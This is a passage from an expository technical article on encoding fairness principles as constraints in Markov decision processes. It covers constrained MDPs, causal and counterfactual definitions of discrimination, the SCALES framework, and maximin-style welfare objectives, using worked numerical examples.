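# Expressing fairness principles as constraints in sequential decision models, with causal definitions of discrimination and harm

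## Sequential decisions, constraints and causal models

Fairness constraints in sequential decision models are mathematical conditions that restrict how an automated system may act when it makes repeated decisions about people, such as who gets medical care, credit or bail. Each decision changes the circumstances of the next. The subject combines two bodies of theory. Operations researchers have long had a model for maximising one quantity while keeping others within limits. Statisticians and computer scientists who study causation have a language for stating what would have happened to a person if something about them had been different.

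A health official can understand "gender should not affect who gets care", but a program cannot check it until someone specifies which quantity to compute and how large it may be. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022), a framework for writing fairness principles into a decision model, gives the example of a government that decides who receives subsidised health care and knows each citizen's gender, health and employment status. The government might want any of three similar-sounding things, each requiring a different computation: that gender has no influence on the decision, that men and women benefit about equally, or that gender influences the decision only through something relevant, such as health.

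Hiding the protected attribute (the characteristic on which decisions should not improperly depend) from a program is not enough to make its decisions fair. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from PowerED, a study that aimed to reduce patients' misuse of opioid painkillers while saving counsellors' time. Each week for twelve weeks, a learning program chose between a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a live call from a counsellor, partly on the basis of the pain the patient reported. The paper cites an earlier finding that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons. A program that relies on reported pain could therefore underestimate these patients' pain and give them fewer live calls, even if their ethnicity was never an input.

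Much of the research on algorithmic fairness developed around prediction, where a system scores each case separately. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, found relatively few attempts to define fairness in terms that fit the Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker who acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has five parts:

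- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a, s')$, a number for how good that step was;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

In the PowerED case, the state would include the patient's latest pain score, the action would be the type of call, and the reward might be the improvement in the patient's behaviour minus the cost of the counsellor's time.

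A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and since chance enters at every step the same policy can produce many trajectories. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} R_{H-1}\right]$$

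Here $R_t$ is the reward received at step $t$, counting from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now. If the horizon is infinite, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If a refusal of care last year still affects a patient's health today, the state has to include a record of it.

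When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a planner can solve the problem by working with the value of each state, the best expected total obtainable from there on. For an infinite horizon that value satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

and the best action is whichever one attains the maximum. When they are unknown, a program has to estimate the values from experience, which is what reinforcement learning does. Either way, an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy of a simple kind: it picks one definite action in each state, with no randomness and no memory. Constraints take that simplicity away.

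### Adding constraints

A designer could try to put fairness into the reward, as a penalty on unfair treatment. The trouble is that a large enough gain elsewhere then pays for any amount of unfairness. The constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) keeps the two apart. It adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_M$, each with a threshold $d_i$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, M$$

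where $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the same expected discounted sum as before with the cost $C_i$ in place of the reward. A policy that stays within every threshold is feasible. "Cost" is only a label for something the designer wants to keep down, which could be money, collisions or a gap between two groups. Balakrishnan and colleagues print the condition with a strict "less than". The usual form, as in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), lets the cost equal the threshold, and even a tiny example shows why that matters.

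Suppose there is one decision and no future. Action $a$ brings reward 1 and cost 1, action $b$ brings neither, and the threshold is 0.5. A policy that chooses $a$ with probability $p$ has expected reward $p$ and expected cost $p$, so the constraint says $p \le 0.5$ and the best choice is $p = 0.5$. Always choosing $a$ breaks the limit. Always choosing $b$ respects it and earns nothing. The best policy tosses a coin. (Under a strict inequality $p$ could creep towards 0.5 for ever and no policy would be best.)

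No penalty on cost reproduces this answer. If we subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, $a$ scores $1 - \lambda$ and $b$ scores 0. The maximiser therefore always picks $a$ when $\lambda < 1$ and $b$ when $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the two tie, so every $p$ scores the same, including $p = 1$, which breaks the limit. Szepesvári (2020) makes the general point in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that even the correct exchange rate between reward and cost does not by itself identify a policy that solves the constrained problem.

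His own example also shows that, under a constraint, the best policy can depend on how likely the process is to start in each state. In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best wherever the process starts. In the example, the process starts in a left-hand state with probability $\beta$ and otherwise in a right-hand one, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns $+1$ on the objective but $-1$ on a second reward, which must not fall below zero on average. Being on the right earns $+1$ on both, and staying on the left earns nothing. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, the best policy is to stay on the left with probability $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$, which is one third if 60% of cases start on the left and three quarters if 80% do. The best treatment of somebody in a given state can therefore depend on who else is in the population, because the constraint applies to the average across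 everybody.

Only a little randomness is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, in the discounted case given above, if any policy is feasible, some optimal policy for a problem with $M$ constraints uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness would. With one constraint, then, the policy has to mix two actions in at most one state.

Allowing randomised policies also makes the computation easier. Any policy determines an occupancy measure, the discounted share of time $x(s,a)$ that the process spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the conditions that make a set of shares possible are linear equations. The problem is therefore a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes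 action $a$ in that state. If the designer insists on policies without randomness, Szepesvári shows that deciding whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start.

People may still insist on decisions made without randomisation. Szepesvári concedes that randomisation is often "just too hard to sell", since random decisions raise questions of accountability and explanation. Two patients with the same record may get different decisions, and an official who has to explain the refusal can give only the random draw as the reason.

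Gan and Mandal (2026) stress in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the constraint bounds only the total cost expected at the start. Low costs early on can offset high costs later, and low-cost trajectories can offset high-cost ones. In the coin-toss example, the policy is feasible even though half of all trajectories have a cost of 1, twice the threshold.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

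A cost function in a constrained MDP takes a state, an action and the next state as inputs, so it can measure only what happened, such as how many visits women and men receive. The principle that gender should not affect who gets care concerns whether a particular woman would have received a visit had she been a man, which counts of visits cannot show. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) states that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. The model must include these assumptions explicitly.

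A structural causal model is the standard way to do so. It has a set of variables $V_1, \dots, V_n$, a set of unobserved background factors $U$ with a probability distribution $P(U)$, and one equation for each variable,

$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, its "parents". All the chance in the model sits in the background factors; once they are fixed, the equations settle everything else. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to produce gives a causal graph, which in the usual case contains no loops. The graph holds less than the equations do, since an arrow means that one variable may influence another but not how.

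An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that $X = x$, and the difference can reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to those who have it. The drug helps resistant patients and hurts the rest. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. But if an official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because it goes mostly to people who would have done well anyway.

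The average effect of $X$ on $Y$ is the difference between the expected values of $Y$ under two such interventions, here $0.25 - 0.40 = -0.15$. A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that passes only along chosen arrows.

A counterfactual concerns the same case that already happened. Computing it takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened.
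2. Change the cause, by replacing its equation with the alternative value.
3. Recompute the outcome from the changed equations, with the inferred background factors.

Pearl illustrates the procedure with a linear equation, $y = \beta x + u$. If $\beta = 2$ and a person has $x = 3$ and $y = 7$, the background factor $u$ must be 1. If $x$ had been 5, $y$ would have been $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$. This result is specific to that person because the calculation keeps their value of $u$, which represents everything particular to them that is not otherwise included in the equation.

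Often the record fits several values of the background factors, and the answer is then a probability. In the drug example, one can ask whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. They make up 48.3% of the population. Only the resistant ones among them would have survived under treatment, and these make up 1.05% of the population, so the probability is 1.05/48.3, or about 2%. No experiment could have produced that figure because, as Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain in *Counterfactual harm*, such a probability concerns one person's outcomes under two incompatible actions, and nobody can observe both. Calculating it requires the equations, or assumptions strong enough to replace them.

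### A decision process as a causal graph

An MDP fits this mould with little effort. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives the equations as

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t)$$

In the graph, each state has an arrow to the action taken in it, and both have arrows to the next state. If the graph includes rewards, each reward has arrows from the state and action that produce it. The policy is one of the equations, and the only one the designer chooses. Adopting a new policy means replacing that equation and letting the change carry through to everything downstream.

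To bring in a protected attribute, Zhang and colleagues use a contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP), a family of decision processes with one member for each value of a fixed context. The context here is the person's group, $G$, which stays the same throughout the trajectory. After the first step their equations have the form

$$S_t = f_S(G, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U^S_t), \quad A_t = \pi_t(G, S_t, U^A_t), \quad R_t = f_R(G, S_t, A_t, U^R_t)$$

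$U^A_t$ is the random draw that a randomised policy uses to choose an action. The diagram has arrows from group $G$ to every state, reward and action. Leaving $G$ out of the policy deletes the arrows from group to action, but group still affects the action through the state. Reported pain causes this problem in the PowerED case.

Counterfactuals in such a process are computed one step at a time. After observing a move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under action $a_t$, one infers which values of $U_t$ could have produced it, then replays the step with a different state or action. The result depends on more than the transition probabilities. Suppose patients have a one-half chance of remaining stable with or without a visit, and one patient who had a visit remained stable. A background factor may keep the same half of patients stable in either case, so that this patient would have been fine without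 the visit. But visits may instead help one half and upset the other, in which case this patient would have got worse without one. The MDP is the same under both explanations. A constraint that mentions counterfactuals therefore raises the question of identification, which is whether the available data and assumptions determine a causal quantity uniquely.

### The home-care example

The following example is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers small enough to check by hand. A local authority decides who receives home-care visits. The population consists of two groups of equal size, $G=0$ and $G=1$. Each person either needs care ($N=1$) or does not ($N=0$), and either receives visits ($D=1$) or does not ($D=0$). Need is more common in group 0:

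| | Share of population | Probability of needing care |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The causal graph has three arrows. One runs from group to need, so the difference in need is an effect of group membership and not a coincidence. The others run from need to the decision and from group to the decision, since the authority may take both into account. As equations,

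$$N = f_N(G, U_N), \qquad D = \pi(G, N, U_D)$$

where $U_N$ stands for everything else that bears on a person's need and $U_D$ for the draw, if the authority uses one. In the terms of an MDP, the pair $(G, N)$ is the state and $D$ is the action. A policy consists of four numbers, the probability of a visit for each combination of group and need.

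## Three ways to put a fairness principle into the model

The local authority in the home-care example must choose four probabilities. A fairness principle can affect the choice by changing what the authority maximises or by ruling out some policies. SCALES, the framework of Balakrishnan and colleagues, allows both, and it separates restrictions that require causal knowledge to check from those that don't. It is meant to give a common format to policymakers who disagree about fairness and who may also misjudge what their own principles would lead to. Once they have written their principles in this format, they can compute the resulting policies and compare them before anyone is refused care.

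### The SCALES model

SCALES starts from the constrained MDP and splits its single reward into several. In the notation used so far, the model is the tuple

$$\langle S, A, P, \gamma, \; R_1, \dots, R_n, \; R_0, \; W, \; C_1, \dots, C_M, \; d_1, \dots, d_M \rangle$$

The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, costs and thresholds are as before. $R_i$ is the reward of stakeholder $i$, who may be anyone the decisions affect. $R_0$ is a shared reward that belongs to no single stakeholder. $W$ is a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's rewards into one number, such as their sum or minimum. The total reward for a step is then

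$$R = R_0 + W(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

In the healthcare example, $R_i$ could be citizen $i$'s benefit from a subsidy, and $R_0$ could be the negative of the government's expense. Suppose subsidies would cost the government 3 and give two citizens benefits of 6 and 2. If $W$ is the sum, the total is $6 + 2 - 3 = 5$, so the subsidies are worthwhile. If $W$ is the minimum, the total is $2 - 3 = -1$, so subsidising nobody is better.

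The full problem puts this reward under two kinds of constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad |E_j(\pi)| \le \tau_j$$

Here $E_j(\pi)$ is a causal effect under policy $\pi$, such as the effect of gender on the decision, and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. Without the absolute value around $E_j$, a constraint meant to rule out policies that favour women would allow a policy that strongly favoured men.

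Balakrishnan and colleagues call the three places where a principle can enter the utility component, the non-causal component and the causal component.

The utility component changes the objective. One example is the Maximin principle, which maximises the reward of the worst-off stakeholder, so $W$ is the minimum of the stakeholders' rewards. This forbids no policy, but policies that neglect the worst-off stakeholder score badly.

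The non-causal component is a constraint that an auditor could check from trajectories alone, with no theory of what caused them. Principles about how much of a resource each person or group receives often take this form. A gap between two groups may not look like a cost that adds up step by step, but it can be turned into one if the group is part of the state and never changes. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the groups' shares of the population, and let $D = 1$ when a person receives a visit. Define

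$$C = \left(\frac{\mathbf{1}[G=0]}{p_0} - \frac{\mathbf{1}[G=1]}{p_1}\right) D$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $C$ is exactly the difference between the two groups' visit rates. In the home-care example each group is half the population, so a visit costs $+2$ in group 0 and $-2$ in group 1. If the authority visits everyone who needs care, the expected cost is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$, which is the gap between 60% and 40%. A second cost with the signs reversed limits the gap in the other direction.

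Trajectories support such a check only if they record the information the fairness measure needs. In *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (2023) compute fairness measures from a history of past decisions. Checking whether men and women are hired at equal rates requires only the list of decisions, but checking this among qualified applicants also requires knowing who was qualified, which an employer never learns about the applicants it turns away.

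The causal component constrains an effect, and Balakrishnan and colleagues use it to express counterfactual fairness and principles about particular causal paths. The designer has to specify a cause, an outcome, the paths along which the effect may or may not travel, and the facts about a person that stay fixed while the cause changes. The framework also assumes no unobserved confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the cause and the outcome.

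Courts sometimes frame discrimination as a counterfactual question. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, cites the American case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), in which the ruling depended on whether the person would have been treated differently if the protected attribute alone had been different.

### Eight principles in the same terms

The table shows how to encode eight principles in the framework. Each encoding follows from the principle's definition. "Benefit" means whatever the decision leads to for the person, such as better health.

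| Principle | What is compared | Cause | Outcome | Paths | Held fixed | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Policies, by the reward of the worst-off stakeholder | None | Reward | None | Nothing | Utility |
| Equity theory | People's ratios of benefit to contribution | None | Benefit | None | Nothing | Non-causal |
| Luck egalitarianism | Average benefit under different luck | An unchosen circumstance | Benefit | All except those through the person's own choices | Nothing | Causal |
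| Group fairness of decisions | Average decision if everyone were in one group or the other | Group | Decision | All | Nothing | Causal |
| Group fairness of outcomes | Average benefit if everyone were in one group or the other | Group | Benefit | All | Nothing | Causal |
| Counterfactual fairness of decisions | One person's decision as a member of each group | Group | Decision | All | What is known about the person | Causal |
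| Counterfactual fairness of outcomes | One person's benefit as a member of each group | Group | Benefit | All | What is known about the person | Causal |
| Path-specific fairness | The decision when group changes along the barred paths only | Group | Decision | Barred paths, such as the direct arrow | Nothing, or what is known about the person | Causal |

The "held fixed" column separates individual fairness from group fairness. A calculation that holds nothing fixed gives an average effect over the whole population, while one that holds the known facts about a person fixed gives a counterfactual for that person.

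Group membership can change the decision for most people even when its average effect is zero. Suppose the authority visits everyone in group 0 who needs care and everyone in group 1 who does not. Need is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, so both groups receive visits at a rate of 60%, and the average effect of group on the decision is zero. Suppose also that anyone who would need care as a member of group 1 would need it as a member of group 0. Then 40% of people would need care in either group, and they would get a visit only in group 0. Another 40% would need care in neither group, and they would get a visit only in group 1. The remaining 20% would get a visit in either group. Changing group would therefore change the decision for 80% of people, but the changes cancel out in the average. This policy satisfies group fairness but violates counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness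 does imply group fairness, because if changing group would alter nobody's chance of a visit, it cannot alter the average.

The "outcome" column separates procedural fairness, which concerns the decision itself, from outcome fairness, which concerns its results. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these action fairness and outcome fairness. Its example is a government training programme that admits two groups equally but benefits one group less because its members have less access to transport or more caring duties. In the paper's data from one such programme, members of one group were almost 20% less likely to obtain an internship than members of another.

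It may be impossible to equalise both outcomes and admission rates. Suppose training raises the chance of a job from 20% to 50% in one group and from 40% to 60% in another. The programme can equalise outcomes by admitting everyone in the first group and half of the second, which gives both groups a 50% chance of a job. It can instead admit both groups with the same probability $p$, but outcomes would then be equal only if $20 + 30p = 40 + 20p$. This gives $p = 2$, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The second group is ahead with or without training, so no common admission rate can close the gap. A common rate could close it only if one group did better than the other with training but worse without it, which is among the conditions that Bian and colleagues state. Where no policy meets both standards, they treat the two kinds of unfairness and the reward as three competing objectives. They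 look for policies that keep the reward high and for which neither kind of unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other.

### Equal rates and the absence of an effect

Group fairness can take two forms in SCALES. Balakrishnan and colleagues define it as the decision being equally likely in each group, which an auditor can check from records. They then encode it as a constraint that group has no total effect on the decision, where the total effect is the combined change along all causal paths. The two conditions are equivalent when nothing influences both group and decision. The home-care graph has no arrow into group, so the rate observed in group 1 is also the rate that would result if everyone belonged to group 1.

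Gender often has this position in a causal graph. Religion and residence status may not, because where a person grew up can affect both these attributes and the services available. Suppose the protected attribute is religion and half the population lives in a city. Group 1 makes up 80% of the city and 20% of the countryside, and more care staff work in the city. The table gives the probability of a visit under two policies.

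| | City, group 0 | City, group 1 | Countryside, group 0 | Countryside, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Policy A ignores religion, so religion has no effect on the decision. But 80% of group 1 receive visits ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4$), compared with 50% of group 0 ($0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4$). Policy B equalizes the rates at 50% by cutting the chance of a visit for everyone in group 1 by 30 percentage points, wherever they live.

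The difference lies in how each calculation weights the two places, $z$:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=g) = \sum_z P(D=1 \mid g, z)\, P(z \mid g)$$

$$P(D=1 \mid do(G=g)) = \sum_z P(D=1 \mid g, z)\, P(z)$$

The observed rate averages over the places where members of the group live, while the causal rate averages over the places where the whole population lives. Under policy B, the causal rates are 0.65 for group 0 and 0.35 for group 1, so the total effect is $-0.30$ although the observed gap is zero. A constraint on observed rates would accept policy B and reject policy A, and a constraint on the total effect would do the opposite.

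The effect still differs from the gap in rates under the assumption of no unobserved confounders. Place is a confounder here, but the authority can observe it and so calculate the effect correctly.

The observed gap is still relevant. A critic of policy A could say that the countryside should have more staff and that people in group 0 suffer from the shortage whether or not their religion caused it. In SCALES, that complaint would be a non-causal constraint on rates or a causal constraint with place as the cause. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues that correlation-based measures, such as equal rates, do not distinguish between the mechanisms that link group and outcome, and that relying on them may increase discrimination in some cases.

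### Earlier translations

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) put fairness constraints on a decision process before Balakrishnan and colleagues did. Their paper, *Fairness with Dynamics*, which appeared in 2021 as *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, gives each decision two rewards. One goes to the decision-maker, such as a bank's profit. The other, the agent reward, measures how good the decision is for the individual, such as whether the bank offers a loan. Their version of demographic parity requires the expected discounted agent reward to be equal, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, for people who start in the majority and people who start in the minority. Their version of equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only.

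They tested the idea on simulated loans. The bank's estimate of an applicant's reliability depends on counts of past repayments and defaults, and a refusal adds to the default count, since a refused applicant may turn to more expensive loans and become poorer. With a tolerance of 0.1, the simulation gave these results for demographic parity:

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
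| Ignores race, no constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores the effects of decisions on applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that includes those effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for every applicant | 10.00 | 0 |

The full constraint removed about three quarters of the gap and reduced the bank's reward by 0.3%. The policy in the second row met the tolerance in a model where lending changes nobody's finances, but missed it once the simulation let applicants' circumstances change. Wen and colleagues took the starting distributions from credit-score data but set the size of the feedback effect by hand, so the simulation shows that feedback can matter, but not how much it matters in real lending.

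Their appendix already contains a causal constraint. It compares minority applicants with majority applicants whose income is set to what it would have been if they had belonged to the minority. Differences that arise through income therefore do not count against the bank, even if past discrimination caused them. The causal change applies only to a person's starting state, and the process then runs as usual. SCALES generalises this by letting the designer choose the cause, the outcome and the causal paths.

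For an exact solution by linear programming, Wen and colleagues need both groups to respond to decisions in the same way. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement. For every pair of groups $i$ and $j$, they require

$$|J_i(\pi) - J_j(\pi)| \le \epsilon$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, or return, of people in group $i$, and each group may have its own transition probabilities. They distinguish this from an ordinary constrained MDP, which limits the return from one signal at a time, whereas their constraint compares returns from different populations. When the model is known the distinction makes little practical difference, because the weighted cost given earlier turns the gap into an ordinary cost, and Satija and colleagues themselves solve that case by linear programming. Their main contribution concerns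 a program that has to learn the model. They prove that, with high probability, it can stay within the limit throughout learning, provided it starts with a policy already known to be fair with some margin to spare. They also acknowledge that the constraint may be met by making the better-off group worse off.

Both papers allow the decision-maker's reward to differ from the reward used to measure fairness, which is an important distinction. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise methods that measure fairness by the decision-maker's utility from each group, because in repeated lending what is good for the bank may not be good for the borrower. SCALES can represent this distinction by giving stakeholders separate rewards, but the designer still has to decide what each reward contains.

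A separate line of work came from planning and robotics, whose researchers had, as Nashed and colleagues describe it, worked largely independently of those studying fair prediction. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), maximise the value of a task subject to a moral principle $\rho(\pi)$ that classifies each policy as either moral or immoral. They give simplified versions of three ethical theories:

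- Under divine command theory, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- Under prima facie duties, the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance.
- Under virtue ethics, every action must match what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

All three would be non-causal constraints in SCALES. The duties version is a constrained MDP with one cost. For the other two, the cost is 1 whenever the policy enters a forbidden state or departs from the exemplar, and the threshold is zero.

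Svegliato and colleagues argue against writing ethics into the reward, because small changes to a reward can have large and unexpected effects on behaviour, and because a single number mixes the task with values that may not be comparable to it. They asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a simulated car obey a speed rule, once by changing the reward and once by stating duties. Every policy built from duties obeyed the rule and was otherwise optimal. Most of the policies built by changing the reward either broke the rule or were otherwise suboptimal. Stating duties took 24 minutes on average, while changing the reward took 45. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the coin-toss example, where it was also hard to find a penalty that had the same effect as a constraint.

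The objection applies in part to SCALES. Maximin enters through the objective, which adds people's welfare to a shared reward that may include the government's expense. In the example of the two citizens, the government refused the subsidies under Maximin because a cost of 3 outweighed a minimum benefit of 2. Someone had to choose the units that made those two numbers comparable. A designer who does not want expense to outweigh the welfare of the worst-off person can remove expense from the reward and cap it instead.

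### What later work took up

Later researchers have mostly developed one part of the framework at a time. *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints* (2025) keeps the causal constraint but applies it to a program that must learn while making a series of separate decisions. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure long-term unfairness as the difference between groups in how much their members' qualifications are expected to improve. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) puts fairness in the objective, with algorithms that can maximise the reward of the worst-off group even when combinations of attributes make the number of groups exponentially large.

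Other work changes what the program learns from. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that removes information about the protected attribute from the training data, so that the program can learn a policy without an explicit fairness constraint. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies constraints, including counterfactual fairness, to the training of a reward model. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The fairness constraint therefore applies while the reward is being learned, whereas in SCALES the designer writes down the rewards and constrains the policy.

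## Maximin, equity theory and luck egalitarianism in the model

Three of the eight principles in the SCALES table concern how benefits should be shared: maximin, equity theory and luck egalitarianism. Each had its own literature before anyone wrote it as a formula, and writing the formula requires choosing between interpretations that can lead to opposite policies.

### Maximin at each step or over the whole run

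SCALES takes the reward of the worst-off person at every step and then adds up the results. Leaving aside discounting and the shared reward, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \min_i R_{i,t}\right]$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s reward at step $t$. Suppose the local authority has one care worker for two people over two weeks. Each week the worker can visit one of them, which is worth 1 to that person and nothing to the other, or phone both, which is worth 0.1 to each. If the worker visits a different person each week, somebody goes without each week, so both minima are 0 and so is the score. Visiting the same person twice also scores 0. Phoning both people each week scores $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ and wins, although alternating would give each person a total of 1, five times as much.

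The alternative is to add up each person's rewards first and then take the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\min_i \sum_t R_{i,t}\right]$$

Alternating now scores 1, the phone calls score 0.2, and visiting the same person twice scores 0. The choice between the two formulas depends on whether a benefit in one week can make up for going without in another. It probably can if the visits are for company. If they bring pain relief, a visit next week does little for somebody in pain now, so the case for the step-by-step version is stronger.

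Planning with totals is harder because the best action depends on what people have already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people have received 10 and 2, and one more unit is available. Giving it to the second person raises the minimum to 3, while giving it to the first leaves it at 2. If the totals had been 2 and 10, the first person should get the unit, even though the state is otherwise the same.

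Their remedy is to add everyone's running total to the state and to reward each step by the amount it raises welfare. In the home-care case, the first visit gets a reward of 0 because the minimum stays at 0, and a visit to the other person then gets a reward of 1. These increases always add up to the final minimum. A designer could do the same in SCALES by using the increase as the shared reward $R_0$. However, this makes the state space much larger. After 20 visits among ten people, there are about ten million possible sets of totals.

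### Before or after chance has done its work

Suppose the authority tosses a coin once and sends the worker to the winner in both weeks. Each person's expected total is one visit, so the minimum of the expected totals is 1. But whichever way the coin lands, one person gets two visits and the other none, so the expected minimum is 0. The table compares the three ways of scoring a policy.

| Policy | Sum of weekly minima (SCALES) | Expected minimum of totals | Minimum of expected totals |
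|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the same person both weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, visit the winner both weeks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each week | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone both people each week | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores never fall from left to right. Under the expected minimum, a single coin toss scores no higher than favouritism, even though it gives both people the same chance. Under the minimum of expected totals, the toss scores the same as alternating, even though it always leaves one person with nothing.

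*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines minimum welfare in the second way, as the smallest expected return. Siddique and colleagues also aim for the welfare of expected returns, and they reject expected welfare because it cannot guarantee fair treatment. Yet the equation they prove for their enlarged state gives expected welfare, and they wrongly treat the two goals as equivalent. When there is only one week to plan for, the expected minimum is higher for the phone calls (0.1) than for a coin toss (0), while the minimum of expected rewards is higher for the coin toss (0.5) than for the phone calls (0.1).

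The minimum of expected totals is also easier to compute when the model is known. Each person's expected total is a weighted sum of occupancy shares, so a planner can use a linear program to maximise a number $z$, subject to every person's expected total being at least $z$. The planner doesn't need a record of past rewards.

All versions of maximin rank distributions only by how well off the worst-off person is. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, compares two distributions among three people, $(6, 6, 2)$ and $(55, 5, 2)$. Maximin ranks them equally because the worst-off person has 2 in both. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person, who has 6 in the first distribution and 5 in the second, so it ranks the first higher.

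Recent work on reinforcement learning often uses a more general rule, the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off and takes a weighted sum,

$$W(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the smallest amount anybody has. Equal weights give the ordinary sum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three other cases. A weight of 1 on the worst-off and 0 on the rest gives maximin, a small weight $\varepsilon$ on all the others gives "regularized" maximin, and leximin is the limit as each weight becomes infinitely larger than the next. The last two can disagree. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Gibson's distributions score 3.2 and 8, so regularised maximin picks the one that leximin rejects.

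Putting such a function in the objective doesn't guarantee that a learning program will help the worst-off. In one test by Siddique and colleagues, an agent harvested four crops, each counted as a stakeholder. A standard algorithm, PPO, collected about 700 in total when trained on the sum, but only 0.01 from the worst-off crop. It collected 483 in total and 52 from the worst-off crop when trained on the Gini function instead. Two other algorithms trained on the same function still collected 0.05 or less from that crop. The paper's own method, which adjusts a finished PPO policy without retraining it, collected 804 in total but only 0.03 from the worst-off crop.

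### Rawls's difference principle

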